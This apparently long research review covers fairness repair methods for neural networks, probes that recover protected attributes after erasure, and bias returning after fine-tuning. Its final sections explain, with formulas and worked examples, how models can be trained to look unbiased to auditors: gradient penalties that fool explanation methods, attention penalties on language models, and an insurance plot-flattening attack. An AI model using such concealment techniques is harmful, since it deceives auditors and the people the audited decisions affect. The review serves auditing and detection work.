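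The results were better on intensive-care records, where the repair used data from about 7,200 patients. When the task was to predict death in hospital, gradient descent/ascent reduced the gap in true positive rates from 11 points to 1 for age, from 8 to 2 for marital status and from 5 to 0 for type of insurance. Balanced accuracy fell by no more than a point.

Strong bias is harder to remove without losing accuracy. On one synthetic dataset, the original network's positive prediction rates for the two groups differed by 49 percentage points. The repair cut this gap to 3 points, but balanced accuracy fell from 87% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. For heavily biased networks, Marcinkevičs and colleagues recommend retraining from scratch or adjusting the outputs instead.

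### SWiFT on images from other sources

Yan and colleagues tested SWiFT on images from six collections the network had not seen. They trained skin classifiers on about 45,000 images from the ISIC collection to distinguish melanoma from other lesions, and chest classifiers on about 61,500 MIMIC-CXR images to detect a collapsed lung. The repair set, which they call the "external dataset", comes from the same source as the training data. It had about 3,600 images for skin tone, 11,000 for gender on skin images, and 10,000 to 15,000 for age and gender on chest X-rays.

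They compared SWiFT with nine alternatives, counting the untouched network as one. The table gives the equalized-odds gap, which is zero when error rates match, and the AUC for a ResNet-50:

| Attribute | Test data | Gap before | Gap after | Best rival's gap | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | Fitzpatrick-17k | 0.159 | 0.096 | 0.113 | 0.586 | 0.668 |
| Skin tone | DDI | 0.113 | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.601 | 0.625 |
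| Gender | Atlas | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.788 | 0.789 |
| Gender | PAD-UFES-20 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.717 | 0.728 |
| Gender | CheXpert (chest) | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.871 | 0.880 |
| Gender | NIH (chest) | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.785 | 0.791 |
| Age | CheXpert (chest) | 0.051 | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| Age | NIH (chest) | 0.078 | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.785 | 0.792 |

The gap shrank in every row and accuracy didn't fall, which is encouraging for a repair that never used images from the test sources. The improvements for gender on chest X-rays are too small to be informative, since the gaps varied by 0.004 to 0.016 between the five training runs. The age result on CheXpert depended on the architecture, and with a DenseNet-121 the gap only fell from 0.048 to 0.042.

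Skin tone shows the largest improvement, but the classifier barely works on those images. An AUC of 0.586 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.668 is still poor. The choice of architecture mattered more than the repair. An unrepaired EfficientNet-B3 had a gap of 0.047 on Fitzpatrick-17k, half that of the repaired ResNet-50. SWiFT reduced the EfficientNet-B3 gap to 0.019.

Yan and colleagues criticise some rival methods for "levelling down", or making groups more equal mainly by serving the better-off group worse. Their own method, SWiFT, seems to do some of this too. When they divided patients into six skin-tone groups, SWiFT reduced the difference in AUC between the best and worst groups from 0.048 to 0.030. The worst group's AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.596, so the best group's must have dropped from about 0.637 to 0.626. With five age groups, by the same calculation, both the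 worst and the best improved.

Yan and colleagues chose the number of fine-tuning epochs after looking at results on Fitzpatrick-17k and CheXpert, so the test data were not fully held out either.

### Balance or mask?

The repair set is balanced across groups, so fine-tuning on it might reduce bias even without SWiFT's mask. Yan and colleagues ran enough variants to separate some of these effects. All of these results are for a ResNet-50, and the fairness term is the bias measure in SWiFT's loss:

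| Version | Skin-tone gap, Fitzpatrick-17k | AUC, Fitzpatrick-17k | Gender gap, Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.159 | 0.586 | 0.031 |
| Balanced data only | 0.160 | 0.586 | 0.022 |
| Fairness term, unbalanced data | 0.131 | 0.589 | 0.041 |
| Fairness term, balanced data | 0.123 | 0.587 | 0.040 |
| SWiFT with a random mask | 0.128 | 0.615 | 0.017 |
| SWiFT | 0.096 | 0.668 | 0.010 |

For skin tone, balancing the data alone did not reduce the gap. Adding the fairness term produced a little over half of the total reduction, and a random mask did no better. The rest seems to come from choosing the right weights, although the standard deviation of SWiFT's gap was 0.026, nearly as large as SWiFT's advantage over the random mask. The mask's effect on AUC is clearer.

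For gender, balance alone gave about 40% of the reduction, and the fairness term without a mask widened the gap. These gaps are small and the Atlas collection has only 1,011 images, so the ranking of the methods could easily change.

On the chest X-rays, the choice of which head weights to reset mattered most. The age gap on CheXpert started at 0.051. It fell to 0.044 with no reset, 0.043 after resetting the whole head, and 0.025 after resetting only the weights the mask selected.

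Nobody ran the full SWiFT method on an unbalanced repair set. SWiFT calculates its mask from balanced data, so balancing the data may contribute more to its results than these comparisons suggest.

*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (2026) also found that balanced sampling had a limited effect. Balanced sampling alone left an AUC gap of 0.027 between the sexes in pneumonia detection, while adversarial training alone left a gap of 0.003. Combining the two reduced the excess of false positives among women but widened the gap in true positive rates.

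### New hospitals and real use

Marcinkevičs and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a network trained at one hospital and repaired at three others, each using its own patients, but their X-ray experiment used data from a single hospital. Yan and colleagues tested their network on data from other sources but repaired it with data from the original source. Neither group tested what happens when a new hospital repairs a network with its own few thousand images and then uses it on later patients.

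The decision threshold is one likely source of problems. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested classifiers on CheXpert using thresholds tuned on NIH data. One network's true positive rate for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, even though it still ranked patients well, with an AUC above 0.82. At 0.8%, the gap in true positive rate between any two large groups would probably look tiny, because the network misses nearly everyone with the condition.

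Rates that are equal at one threshold can also be unequal at another. Suppose the scores of sick women and sick men are both normally distributed with a mean of 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for women and 2 for men. At a threshold of 1, the network detects half of each group. At 2, it detects 16% of the women and 31% of the men.

No published study appears to have followed a classifier repaired in this way through clinical use. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of bias reduction in medicine and found none with full validation in real clinical use and long-term monitoring of fairness. The search stopped in October 2024 and excluded work that used MIMIC data mainly for technical benchmarking, so the review provides little evidence about SWiFT or the methods most similar to it.

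Reviews of narrower fields found the same gap. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) covers 78 studies, none of which validated a bias-reduction method on future patients. Most of the studies reviewed in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) had no clearly independent group of future patients for testing. New methods are still published with limited tests. For example, *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) used only one dataset and left testing at other hospitals to future work.

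Small groups will make such studies difficult. *Reducing demographic bias in biomedical machine learning for cancer detection* (2026) tested a different kind of correction, for a cancer blood test, on an independent group that included 68 African American patients. Only three of them (4.4%) had cancer. Before the correction, the test's AUC for these patients was 0.75, with a confidence interval from 0.27 to 1.00, so the data were compatible with anything from a test that was worse than chance to a perfect one.

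### What equal error rates leave open

If error rates are equal on a large test set, the network is no more likely to be wrong for one group than for the other, at least at that threshold and for similar patients. That may be what a hospital cares about most, but the network could still be using the attribute.

Suppose breast tissue hides part of the lungs on an X-ray, so that signs of disease add one point less to a woman's score. A network could recognise that the patient is a woman and add the point back, which could make its error rates equal for women and men. A network that ignored sex would miss more sick women. The methods of Marcinkevičs and Yan reward either kind of network, as long as the measured gap is small.

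Unequal results don't prove that a network uses the attribute either. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied large pretrained networks on MIMIC-CXR. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear model could predict from it, retrained a linear classifier on the remainder and measured how much its AUC fell:

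| Attribute | AUC for reading it from the activations | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers relied little on the linear signal for sex or race, though it was easy to read. Yet the AUC for a typical diagnosis differed by 0.069 between the best and worst of four racial groups. In the six networks tested, removing the race signal changed this difference only from 0.071 to 0.070, and also removing the signals for heart failure and an irregular heartbeat raised it to 0.079. Kim and colleagues think the difference comes mostly from how diseases appear and how common they are in each group, plus chance variation in the smaller groups.

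Their test retrained the classifier after each removal, so a small drop in performance shows only that the classifier can do without the linear signal. The original classifier may still have used it. The test also used frozen networks, and fine-tuning might change the result.

Yan and colleagues did not run a comparable test on their repaired networks. After the repair, their heatmaps of a few skin images highlight the lesion more clearly and the surrounding skin less. But skin tone also affects the lesion's colour and its contrast with the surrounding skin, so a network could focus on the lesion and still respond to skin tone.

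## Attempts to recover the attribute after debiasing

A debiased network may have equal error rates across groups and still encode the protected attribute in its activations. To check, researchers freeze the network, run examples labelled with the attribute through it, and train a new probe to predict the attribute from the activations. They then test the probe on unseen examples and compare its accuracy with that of guessing. If 54% of the people are men, always answering "man" is right 54% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on women and the accuracy on men, so guessing scores 50% whatever the proportion of men.

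### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the attribute, but not that the head uses it. The information may also come from features needed for the task, since hair colour alone helps to predict gender in CelebA.

A network may still encode the attribute even if a probe fails to recover it, because the probe may be the wrong kind or trained on too few examples. A linear probe, for example, can miss an attribute that the network encodes nonlinearly.

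With a gradient penalty, the choice of which layer to probe also matters. RR-ClArC freezes the feature extractor, so probing it gives the same result before and after the repair, however well the repair worked. Probing the hidden layers of a VGG-16's head would be more informative.

### New attackers against the training adversary

In adversarial debiasing, the adversary acts as a probe for the attribute during training, but its failure does not prove that the attribute is gone. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) tested whether gender could still be recovered from a debiased system that recommends films or music. The system compresses a person's viewing or listening history into a short vector, then predicts what else the person might like. Gender is not an input, but it can be inferred from people's tastes.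 During training, an adversary tried to predict gender from the vector, and gradient reversal trained the system to make that prediction harder. The researchers then froze the system and trained a new attacker network to predict gender from the same vectors.

On film ratings from 6,040 people, the new attacker's balanced accuracy was 70.7% for the ordinary system and 57.2% for the debiased one. On the listening records of 19,972 people, it was 71.7% and 60.9%. Across a range of reversal strengths, the new attackers consistently outperformed the training adversary, which came close to 50% on the film data. Ganhör and colleagues kept the version of the system on which the training adversary did worst, so that adversary's score may overstate how well the debiasing worked.

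The debiasing seems to have done little harm to the film recommendations. Their standard quality score fell from 0.621 to 0.593, but an ordinary system trained to its last epoch scored 0.591, so overtraining can explain the drop.

### Projecting until nonlinear classifiers fail

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, use the attacker to change the activations directly. Their method, Iterative Gradient-Based Projection (IGBP), trains a small neural network to predict gender from an activation vector x. Its score f(x) is positive for one gender and negative for the other. The method then moves every vector to where the score should be zero:

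x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / |∇f(x)|²

For example, if the score is 3 and its gradient is (2, 1), the vector moves by −(3/5) × (2, 1), or (−1.2, −0.6). That changes the score by −2.4 − 0.6 = −3, which brings it to 0, the classifier's decision boundary. The formula doesn't require the person's actual gender. With a linear classifier, it reduces to one step of INLP, the linear erasure method. With a neural network, it is exact only if the gradient stays constant along the vector's path, so some vectors will miss the boundary. IGBP then trains a new classifier on the moved vectors and repeats the process.

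Iskander and colleagues avoided the gradient of the usual logarithmic loss because it shrinks towards zero when predictions are confident, as it does in GMBM's penalty. Here, the confident predictions are for the people whose gender is easiest to recognise.

They tested IGBP on short biographies, where the task is to predict a profession, and on tweets, where the task is to predict sentiment and the race label is based on the writer's dialect. All figures are percentages, except the gaps in true positive rates, which are in percentage points:

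| Activations | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy | Task accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, BERT | Gender | 99.3 → 69.7 | 79.9 → 78.8 | 15.6 → 9.9 |
| Biographies, BERT fine-tuned on the task | Gender | 98.5 → 65.5 | 85.2 → 83.7 | 13.5 → 9.6 |
| Tweets | Race | 75.7 → 56.5 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 30.2 → 9.2 |

The attackers had two hidden layers, one more than the classifiers that guided the projection, so they were a harder test than those classifiers. IGBP hid much more gender information than INLP, which left the attacker with 95.8% accuracy in the first row. But attackers still did better after IGBP than guessing, which is right about 54% of the time on these biographies, so a good deal of gender information remained.

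In the same experiment on word vectors, which method did better depended on the attacker. INLP did slightly better against a linear attacker, which was right 55.0% of the time after INLP and 56.6% after IGBP. A nonlinear attacker was right 94.4% of the time after INLP but only 69.9% after IGBP.

Using larger networks to guide the projection reduced the gap between groups only a little further. IGBP also slows the network down, because every classifier in the sequence has to run each time the network does.

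### When the probe points the wrong way

INLP, IGBP and adversarial training all assume that a probe trained to find gender will use only gender features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it may also use task features, even when gender features alone would give it perfect accuracy.

An invented example with two activations, one for hair colour and one for gender, shows why:

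| Person | Hair | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | 1 | 1 |
| Dark-haired woman | −1 | 3 |
| Dark-haired man | −1 | −1 |
| Blond man | 1 | −3 |

The sign of the gender activation identifies everyone's gender, so a probe with weights (0, 1) makes no mistakes. The nearest people are at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe with weights (½, ½) also makes no mistakes, but everyone is at distance 1.41 from its boundary. A support vector machine picks the second probe because its boundary is farther from the nearest people.

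INLP would then delete the direction (1, 1), which turns the hair activation into (hair − gender)/2. Suppose the head uses only the hair activation. A blond woman and a blond man both score 1 before the deletion, but afterwards the woman scores 0 and the man scores 2, so the head's output now depends on gender.

A gradient penalty along (1, 1) has the same effect. Acting alone, it would move the head's weights from (1, 0) to (½, −½), which gives exactly the same scores. The signal-CAV avoids this error if the four kinds of people are equally common, because the difference between the average woman and the average man is then (0, 4). Balancing the data doesn't help the support vector machine, because its boundary depends on where the nearest people are, not how many there are.

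To test the argument on classifiers that certainly didn't use the unwanted feature, Kumar and colleagues trained each one on examples that all had the same value of that feature. They then applied INLP while keeping the classifier fixed. A good removal method should not affect such a classifier.

INLP greatly reduced the classifiers' accuracy on their main tasks. On artificial sentences, where the task was to spot a number word and the unwanted feature was sentence length, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing. It fell faster when length and label were more strongly correlated. When the task was to detect contradictions and the unwanted feature was a negation word, accuracy fell to the level of guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On tweets, with the author's gender or race as the unwanted feature, accuracy fell below 60% whenever that feature was correlated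 with the label.

Stopping early can also make the classifier more sensitive to the attribute. In one run on the artificial sentences, when accuracy started to drop, changing a sentence's length altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger change than before the removal. A drop in accuracy after INLP is therefore poor evidence that the original classifier used the attribute, although researchers have treated it as such.

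Adversarial training did little better. It reduced reliance on negation words without eliminating it, and brought no significant reduction on the tweets. On the artificial sentences, it produced a classifier that used length, which the classifier from ordinary training had ignored.

These experiments also show why a probe's accuracy can be hard to interpret. If the task label and the attribute agree in 80% of examples, a probe can predict the attribute with 80% accuracy from activations that contain only the task label. An accuracy of 80% after debiasing could therefore mean that the attribute was completely removed or that the network still uses it.

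Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the output. Their spuriousness score compares a classifier's accuracy on bias-conflicting examples, A, with that of a classifier known not to use the attribute, A*:

score = |1 − A / A*|

For instance, an accuracy of 60% against 80% gives a score of 0.25. On the artificial sentences, changing the length and observing the output showed how much the output depended on length. The score correlated at 0.83 with this measured dependence.

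Their proofs assume fixed activations that separate neatly into task features and attribute features, and their experiments cover only INLP and adversarial training. They conjecture that other methods guided by probes fail in similar ways.

### Reading the attribute among people with the same label

He and colleagues show that another audit can also fail. Since the task label itself can reveal the attribute, an auditor might compare an attacker who sees the activations with someone who knows only the label. If the attacker does no better, the activations appear to add no information about the attribute.

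They used activations from large pretrained networks without repairing any classifier. One test was on the New Zealand chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the task and a chest tube as the attribute to hide. They fitted each eraser on one set of patients, trained attackers on a second set, and tested them on a third. The attackers were logistic regressions and small neural networks. The table gives AUCs for a network pretrained on chest X-rays:

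| What the AUC measures | Untouched | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding a tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Finding a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Finding a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The activations passed two common audits after LEACE. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUC of exactly 0.5, but LEACE guarantees that result, so it doesn't show what would happen with new patients. The attack on all patients reached an AUC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker could still detect tubes with an AUC of 0.771.

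Auditing all patients together would also rank the two erasers wrongly. TC-LEACE appears to leak more of the attribute (0.857 against 0.804) because it keeps the information about it that the diagnosis already reveals. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two erasers leak almost the same amount.

Before erasure, a linear classifier distinguished collapsed lungs with a tube from healthy lungs without one with an AUC of 0.949. Hiding the association between tubes and collapsed lungs with LEACE lowered the AUC to 0.614, while TC-LEACE lowered it only to 0.887. The neural network could recover most of the information LEACE had hidden from the linear classifier.

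Another published method uses regression to subtract the part of the activations that the attribute predicts. It performed worse than no erasure. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the neural attacker's AUC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on unmodified activations.

The tube results depend on few patients. Only 34 images in each of the five test sets show a tube without a collapsed lung, and comparisons involving them make up about half of the same-diagnosis score.

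He and colleagues tested whether the pattern held across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes and four pretrained networks. In one pair, for example, smiling was the task and high cheekbones was the attribute to hide. After LEACE, linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces, but neural attackers scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Among people with the same task label, the attackers kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their original advantage over guessing.

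The two kinds of audit gave similar results here. The AUC for the whole population was only about 0.003 higher on average, because most of the pairs were weakly associated. Attackers succeeded mainly because LEACE doesn't hide nonlinear information.

TC-LEACE's advantage also depended on how strong the association was. For the most strongly associated third of the pairs, it avoided about two-thirds of a linear classifier's loss on comparisons between people who differ in the hidden attribute, but it made almost no difference for the middle third and was slightly worse than LEACE for the weakest third. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not significant on the test He and colleagues had fixed in advance. TC-LEACE doesn't stop nonlinear attackers either.

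### Erasers built for nonlinear attackers

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) try to make the whole distribution of activations the same for women and men. Their method, LEOPARD, projects the activations onto a smaller number of dimensions, r, and adjusts the projection to reduce a measure of the difference between the two distributions. In theory, this measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. A smaller r removes more information of every kind. The method works better when LEACE removes linearly encoded gender information first.

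Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that compresses the activations x into a code z, and a decoder that tries to rebuild x from z and the person's gender, c. The loss is

L = |x − decoder(z, c)|² + λ × dependence(z, c)

The second term pushes gender out of the code. The decoder receives gender separately, so the code only has to supply everything else. If the reconstruction were perfect and the code fully independent of gender, the code would retain as much information about x as any gender-free code could.

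Both groups tested their methods on BERT's activations for the biographies, as Iskander and colleagues had done. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Gender, by attacker | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| IGBP | 69.7 | 78.8 |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Encoder of Simai and colleagues | about 56 | about 74 |

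The encoder keeps much more information about professions than LEOPARD while hiding gender about equally well. The comparison is rough because the three groups used different attackers and data splits. Saillenfest and Lemberger averaged five attackers. Simai and colleagues kept the best of three, which is a stricter test, but they also trained five erasers for each method and reported the one with the best trade-off.

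LEOPARD did less well on race, where attackers could identify the dialect of tweets 57.2% of the time, against 53.7% for two older nonlinear methods. It also lost more accuracy on sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to their use of a linear projection, which has to remove many dimensions to hide information that the network has encoded nonlinearly.

Simai and colleagues then tested their own codes with three other kinds of probe: a four-layer neural network, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. On the biographies, all three scored within about three percentage points of guessing. On a set of tweets where guessing gives 50.1%, the neural network identified the dialect 52.9% of the time, but the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%. Auditing with only the neural network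 would have missed more than half of the nearest-neighbour classifier's gain over guessing.

They also tested for dependence without training a probe. A permutation test measures the dependence between codes and labels, then shuffles the labels many times to see how often chance produces a value as large. They ran it on 20 separate samples of the same tweets at each of three sizes. It detected dependence in none of the samples of 1,000, 4 of the samples of 2,000, and 13 of the samples of 5,000. With untouched BERT activations, it always detected dependence, even with 1,000 examples. The erasure was therefore strong but incomplete, and an audit of only 1,000 examples would have missed the remaining dependence.

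Someone who knows how an erasure method works may recover even more of the attribute. In a related experiment on toxic text, new probes detected toxicity 71.3% of the time after one published transformation. When Simai and colleagues reversed the transformation first, the figure rose to 84.9%.

The guarantee for the encoder assumes that gender is independent of all the information worth keeping, which is unlikely when that information includes profession. In a simulation that broke this assumption, the encoder's output continued to hide the attribute but gradually lost the information associated with it. The probes also test for gender across the whole population, so they don't measure how easily it can be predicted among people in the same profession. The incompatibility theorem gives a reason to expect that leakage within professions remains.

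### Training the repaired network again

People often fine-tune debiased networks, which is a harder test than a probe because fine-tuning can change which features the network uses. *Debiasing isn't enough! (2022)* measured bias in several language models and their debiased versions during fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, every 500 steps up to 5,500. Bias rose on every task in both the original and debiased models. In some cases, the debiased versions had higher bias scores than the originals even early on.

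*Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness (2024)* varied how biased the fine-tuning data were. In most cases, the model became more biased during fine-tuning than it had been just after debiasing. The lowest bias scores after fine-tuning were close to the debiased model's score, so that score was roughly a lower bound.

Restricting which weights can change may help. *PEFTDebias (2023)* trains a small set of added parameters to debias the model, then freezes them during later fine-tuning, on the hypothesis that this stops the bias from returning. The evidence for training only a few parameters is mixed. In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models (2023)*, fine-tuning small added modules on a pronoun task left BERT much less biased than fine-tuning all its weights did, but left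 GPT-2 slightly more biased.

Bias also seems to be deeply embedded in language models that have not been debiased. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined over 780 saved versions of models and found that bias appears very early in the first phase of training, then stays largely stable through the later phases. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that debiasing can be transferred between variants of a model, and interprets this as a sign that the underlying representations survive fine-tuning. If they do, debiasing that changes only how the model uses them could be easy to undo.

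These experiments all used language models. The image experiments with gradient penalties described earlier measured the networks at the end of the repair, so they don't show how long its effects would last.

The repair to the toy hair classifier might not last long. Suppose a penalty has brought the collar weight to zero, and somebody then trains the head without the penalty on a dark-haired man in a collar. The score is 0, which means a 50% probability of blond hair, so a step of size 1 moves the collar weight to −0.5. That is about ten times as far as the weight moved from −3 in a step on the same photograph. After three such steps the weight is about −1.17. The frozen feature extractor still detects collars, so retraining only has to restore the head's weight on that activation.

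If a debiased network becomes biased again after fine-tuning on biased data, the debiasing may have only hidden the bias, or the network may have learned it anew from the data. A fair test would include, as a control, a network that never had the bias, fine-tuned on the same data. If the debiased network became biased much faster than the control, that would be good evidence that the old features were still present and usable.

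## Models trained to look unbiased

A developer who only wants a network to pass an audit can use almost the same training as one who wants to repair it. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) deliberately fine-tuned trained networks with a gradient penalty that made a protected attribute look unimportant, then checked whether the networks had become any fairer.

### Hiding a feature from six explanation methods

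Their networks use tables of personal data, where the protected attribute is a column. The loss is

L′ = L + (α/n) Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

L is the ordinary task loss, n is the number of people, and xᵢⱼ is person i's entry in the protected column j. The strength α was 3. Each network trained on this loss for 100 steps, using all the training data at every step.

The experiment used census records, German credit applications, bank marketing records and COMPAS. The attributes were gender, race, age and marital status, paired with the datasets in ten combinations. The networks had between zero and nine hidden layers.

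Explanation methods score how much each input contributed to a decision, and auditors sometimes use them to check for discrimination. Four of the six tested here work directly with slopes. LIME instead changes the inputs at random and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, while SHAP divides the output among the features (here with an approximation that also uses gradients). The table shows how the methods ranked gender in the census data, where 0 is the most important feature and 13 the least. The figures are averages over ten networks with five hidden layers:

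| Method | Average rank, before | Average rank, after | People with gender in the top five, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | 0.1 |
| Gradients × input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485 | 3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,511 | 5.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904 | 0.0 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 28.6 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | 0.1 |

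The LIME result is the most surprising, because LIME doesn't use the gradients that the penalty suppresses. The effect also held for people outside the training data.

Test accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points on three of the datasets, and by 4.2 and 5.8 points for the two attributes in the credit data. Dimanov and colleagues call this a small change, but between 7% and 19% of the test predictions changed, so the modification altered the networks' predictions as well as their explanations. For gender in the census data, 10.3% of predictions changed while accuracy fell by 2.7 points, so about 6.5% of people went from a right answer to a wrong one and 3.8% went the other way.

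To measure fairness, they compared the groups' rates of positive predictions (the difference and the ratio), true positive rates and accuracy. They also used equalized odds and the Theil index, a measure of inequality. The penalty had no consistent effect on any of these measures. It made some networks less fair and some fairer, and hardly changed others.

Dimanov and colleagues reported in an earlier workshop version that networks with up to five hidden layers consistently became more unfair, but their chart seems to show the opposite. Its caption defines the plotted value as the modified network's unfairness minus the original's, so negative values mean unfairness fell, and the axis runs from −0.35 to 0.05. A fall would make sense for the simplest networks, since a network with no hidden layers can't use the gender column if its slope for gender is zero.

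### Unfair without using the attribute

Dimanov and colleagues also constructed an example to show how unfair a model can be even when its output does not depend on gender. The model uses one other feature and gives a good outcome to anyone whose value falls within a certain range. Four of the five people in the example are men, two of whom deserve the good outcome, and the model classifies all four correctly. The fifth is a woman who deserves the good outcome but doesn't get it because her value is outside the range.

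The true positive rate and the accuracy are both 100% for men and 0% for women. Half of the men get the good outcome, compared with none of the women. Adding enough deserving men brings the share of men who get it arbitrarily close to 100%.

With only one woman, a single mistake produces the whole gap, but a gap could also arise with thousands of women if the feature predicts the outcome less well for them. The model in this example ignores gender, so an explanation method that gives gender zero importance is correct, and there is no hidden use of gender for it to miss. But zero importance doesn't imply that the model's errors are equal for men and women.

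### Proxies or flat spots

Dimanov and colleagues suggest two ways in which a network could remain unfair after it stops appearing to depend on gender. One is that other columns reveal gender, as when the census data records a person as a husband or wife.

The other is that the network still uses the gender column, but its output is flat near the data. A gender column has only two values, such as 0 and 1, and the penalty restricts the slope only at those values, so the output can jump between them, like the sigmoid described earlier.

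They favour the second explanation. They also trained networks with the protected column held constant, and these were less accurate than the modified networks, so the modified networks seem to get some information from the column. This is reasonable evidence, but the modified networks also had an extra round of training, which may account for part of the difference.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Integrated gradients add up the slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one, so they should detect a step if the path crosses it, but they also ranked gender near the bottom. Dimanov and colleagues drew partial dependence plots, which show the network's average output when the protected column is set to the same value for everyone, for each value in turn. The penalty sometimes changed these curves considerably, so at least some networks had changed how they responded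 to the attribute. Switching the gender in each person's record and counting how many decisions change would be a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report such a count.

The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that a model with low importance scores can still be unfair, but weaker evidence that these particular networks continued to discriminate by gender while appearing not to.

### Nearly the same loss

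The penalty used for concealment closely resembles two of the penalties used for repair:

| | Quantity differentiated | Direction | Size of the slope | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimanov and colleagues | Task loss | The protected input column | Absolute value | Whole network |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | Task loss | Residual vectors in the activations | Squared | Whole main network |
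| Dreyer and colleagues | Logits | A CAV in the activations | Squared | Head only |

The concealment penalty, like the one in GMBM (the method of Dwivedi and colleagues), uses the gradient of the task loss, so it shrinks when the network is confidently right. But it is much stronger than GMBM's. In the earlier invented head, the loss has a slope of −0.054 along the bias axis for a confident example. With the published settings, GMBM would add about 0.00003 to the loss for that slope, and the concealment penalty would add 0.16. GMBM also squares the slope, which makes its push on small slopes very weak, while the concealment penalty takes the absolute value, which pushes equally on large and small slopes. Dimanov and colleagues chose the absolute value partly for this reason.

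The same method works on other kinds of explanation. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) adds a penalty to a language model's task loss for attention to forbidden words, such as those that indicate gender.

The formulas are the same whether the developer wants to remove a bias or hide it, but the choice of direction gives some indication of which. A penalty on the gender column alone targets the number an auditor is likely to check, and the model can still use every proxy for gender. A signal-CAV for gender at least includes the average effect of the proxies. But a developer could pick a badly aligned CAV, reduce the sensitivity along it to zero and report success, so an auditor should estimate the direction independently.

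If gender still helps a model predict the training labels, the easiest solution may be to keep using it and flatten the output at the training examples. Balanced data remove much of that benefit. But the choice of data doesn't neatly separate repairs that remove bias from those that only hide it, because Dreyer and colleagues also fine-tuned on the original biased data.

The best way to distinguish networks that ignore the cue from those that only look insensitive to it is to use tests that the penalty did not optimise. Dreyer and colleagues added the cue to the test images, and networks that had only learned to look insensitive would not have gained so much accuracy on them. The same test showed that the hidden message still affected the VGG-16 trained on skin photographs, despite its almost ideal TCAV score. An audit that relied on that score would have been wrong about the network, even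 though its developers were not trying to conceal anything.

### Insurance models with neutral plots

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' guidelines say that US insurers using tree-based models should supply plots showing how each feature relates to the prediction. Partial dependence plots are a common choice. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, showed how to make such a plot flat while changing very few real predictions.

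Their attack works because the plots include people who don't exist. Setting everyone's age to 20 produces some 20-year-olds with forty years of driving experience. Xin and colleagues train a classifier, c, to distinguish real records from made-up ones whose features are drawn independently. The altered model is

a(x) = (1 − c(x)) f(x) + c(x) g(x)

If a record looks real, c is 0 and the model gives its original prediction, f. If the record looks made up, c is 1 and the model gives a compensating value, g, chosen to bring the average to whatever the attacker wants.

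Suppose the attacker wants the plot to show 0.10 claims a year at every age. At age 20, 40% of the records look real and the original model predicts an average of 0.16 for them. The other 60% must then get

g = (0.10 − 0.4 × 0.16) / 0.6 = 0.06

The average is now 0.10, and real 20-year-olds still get the higher prediction.

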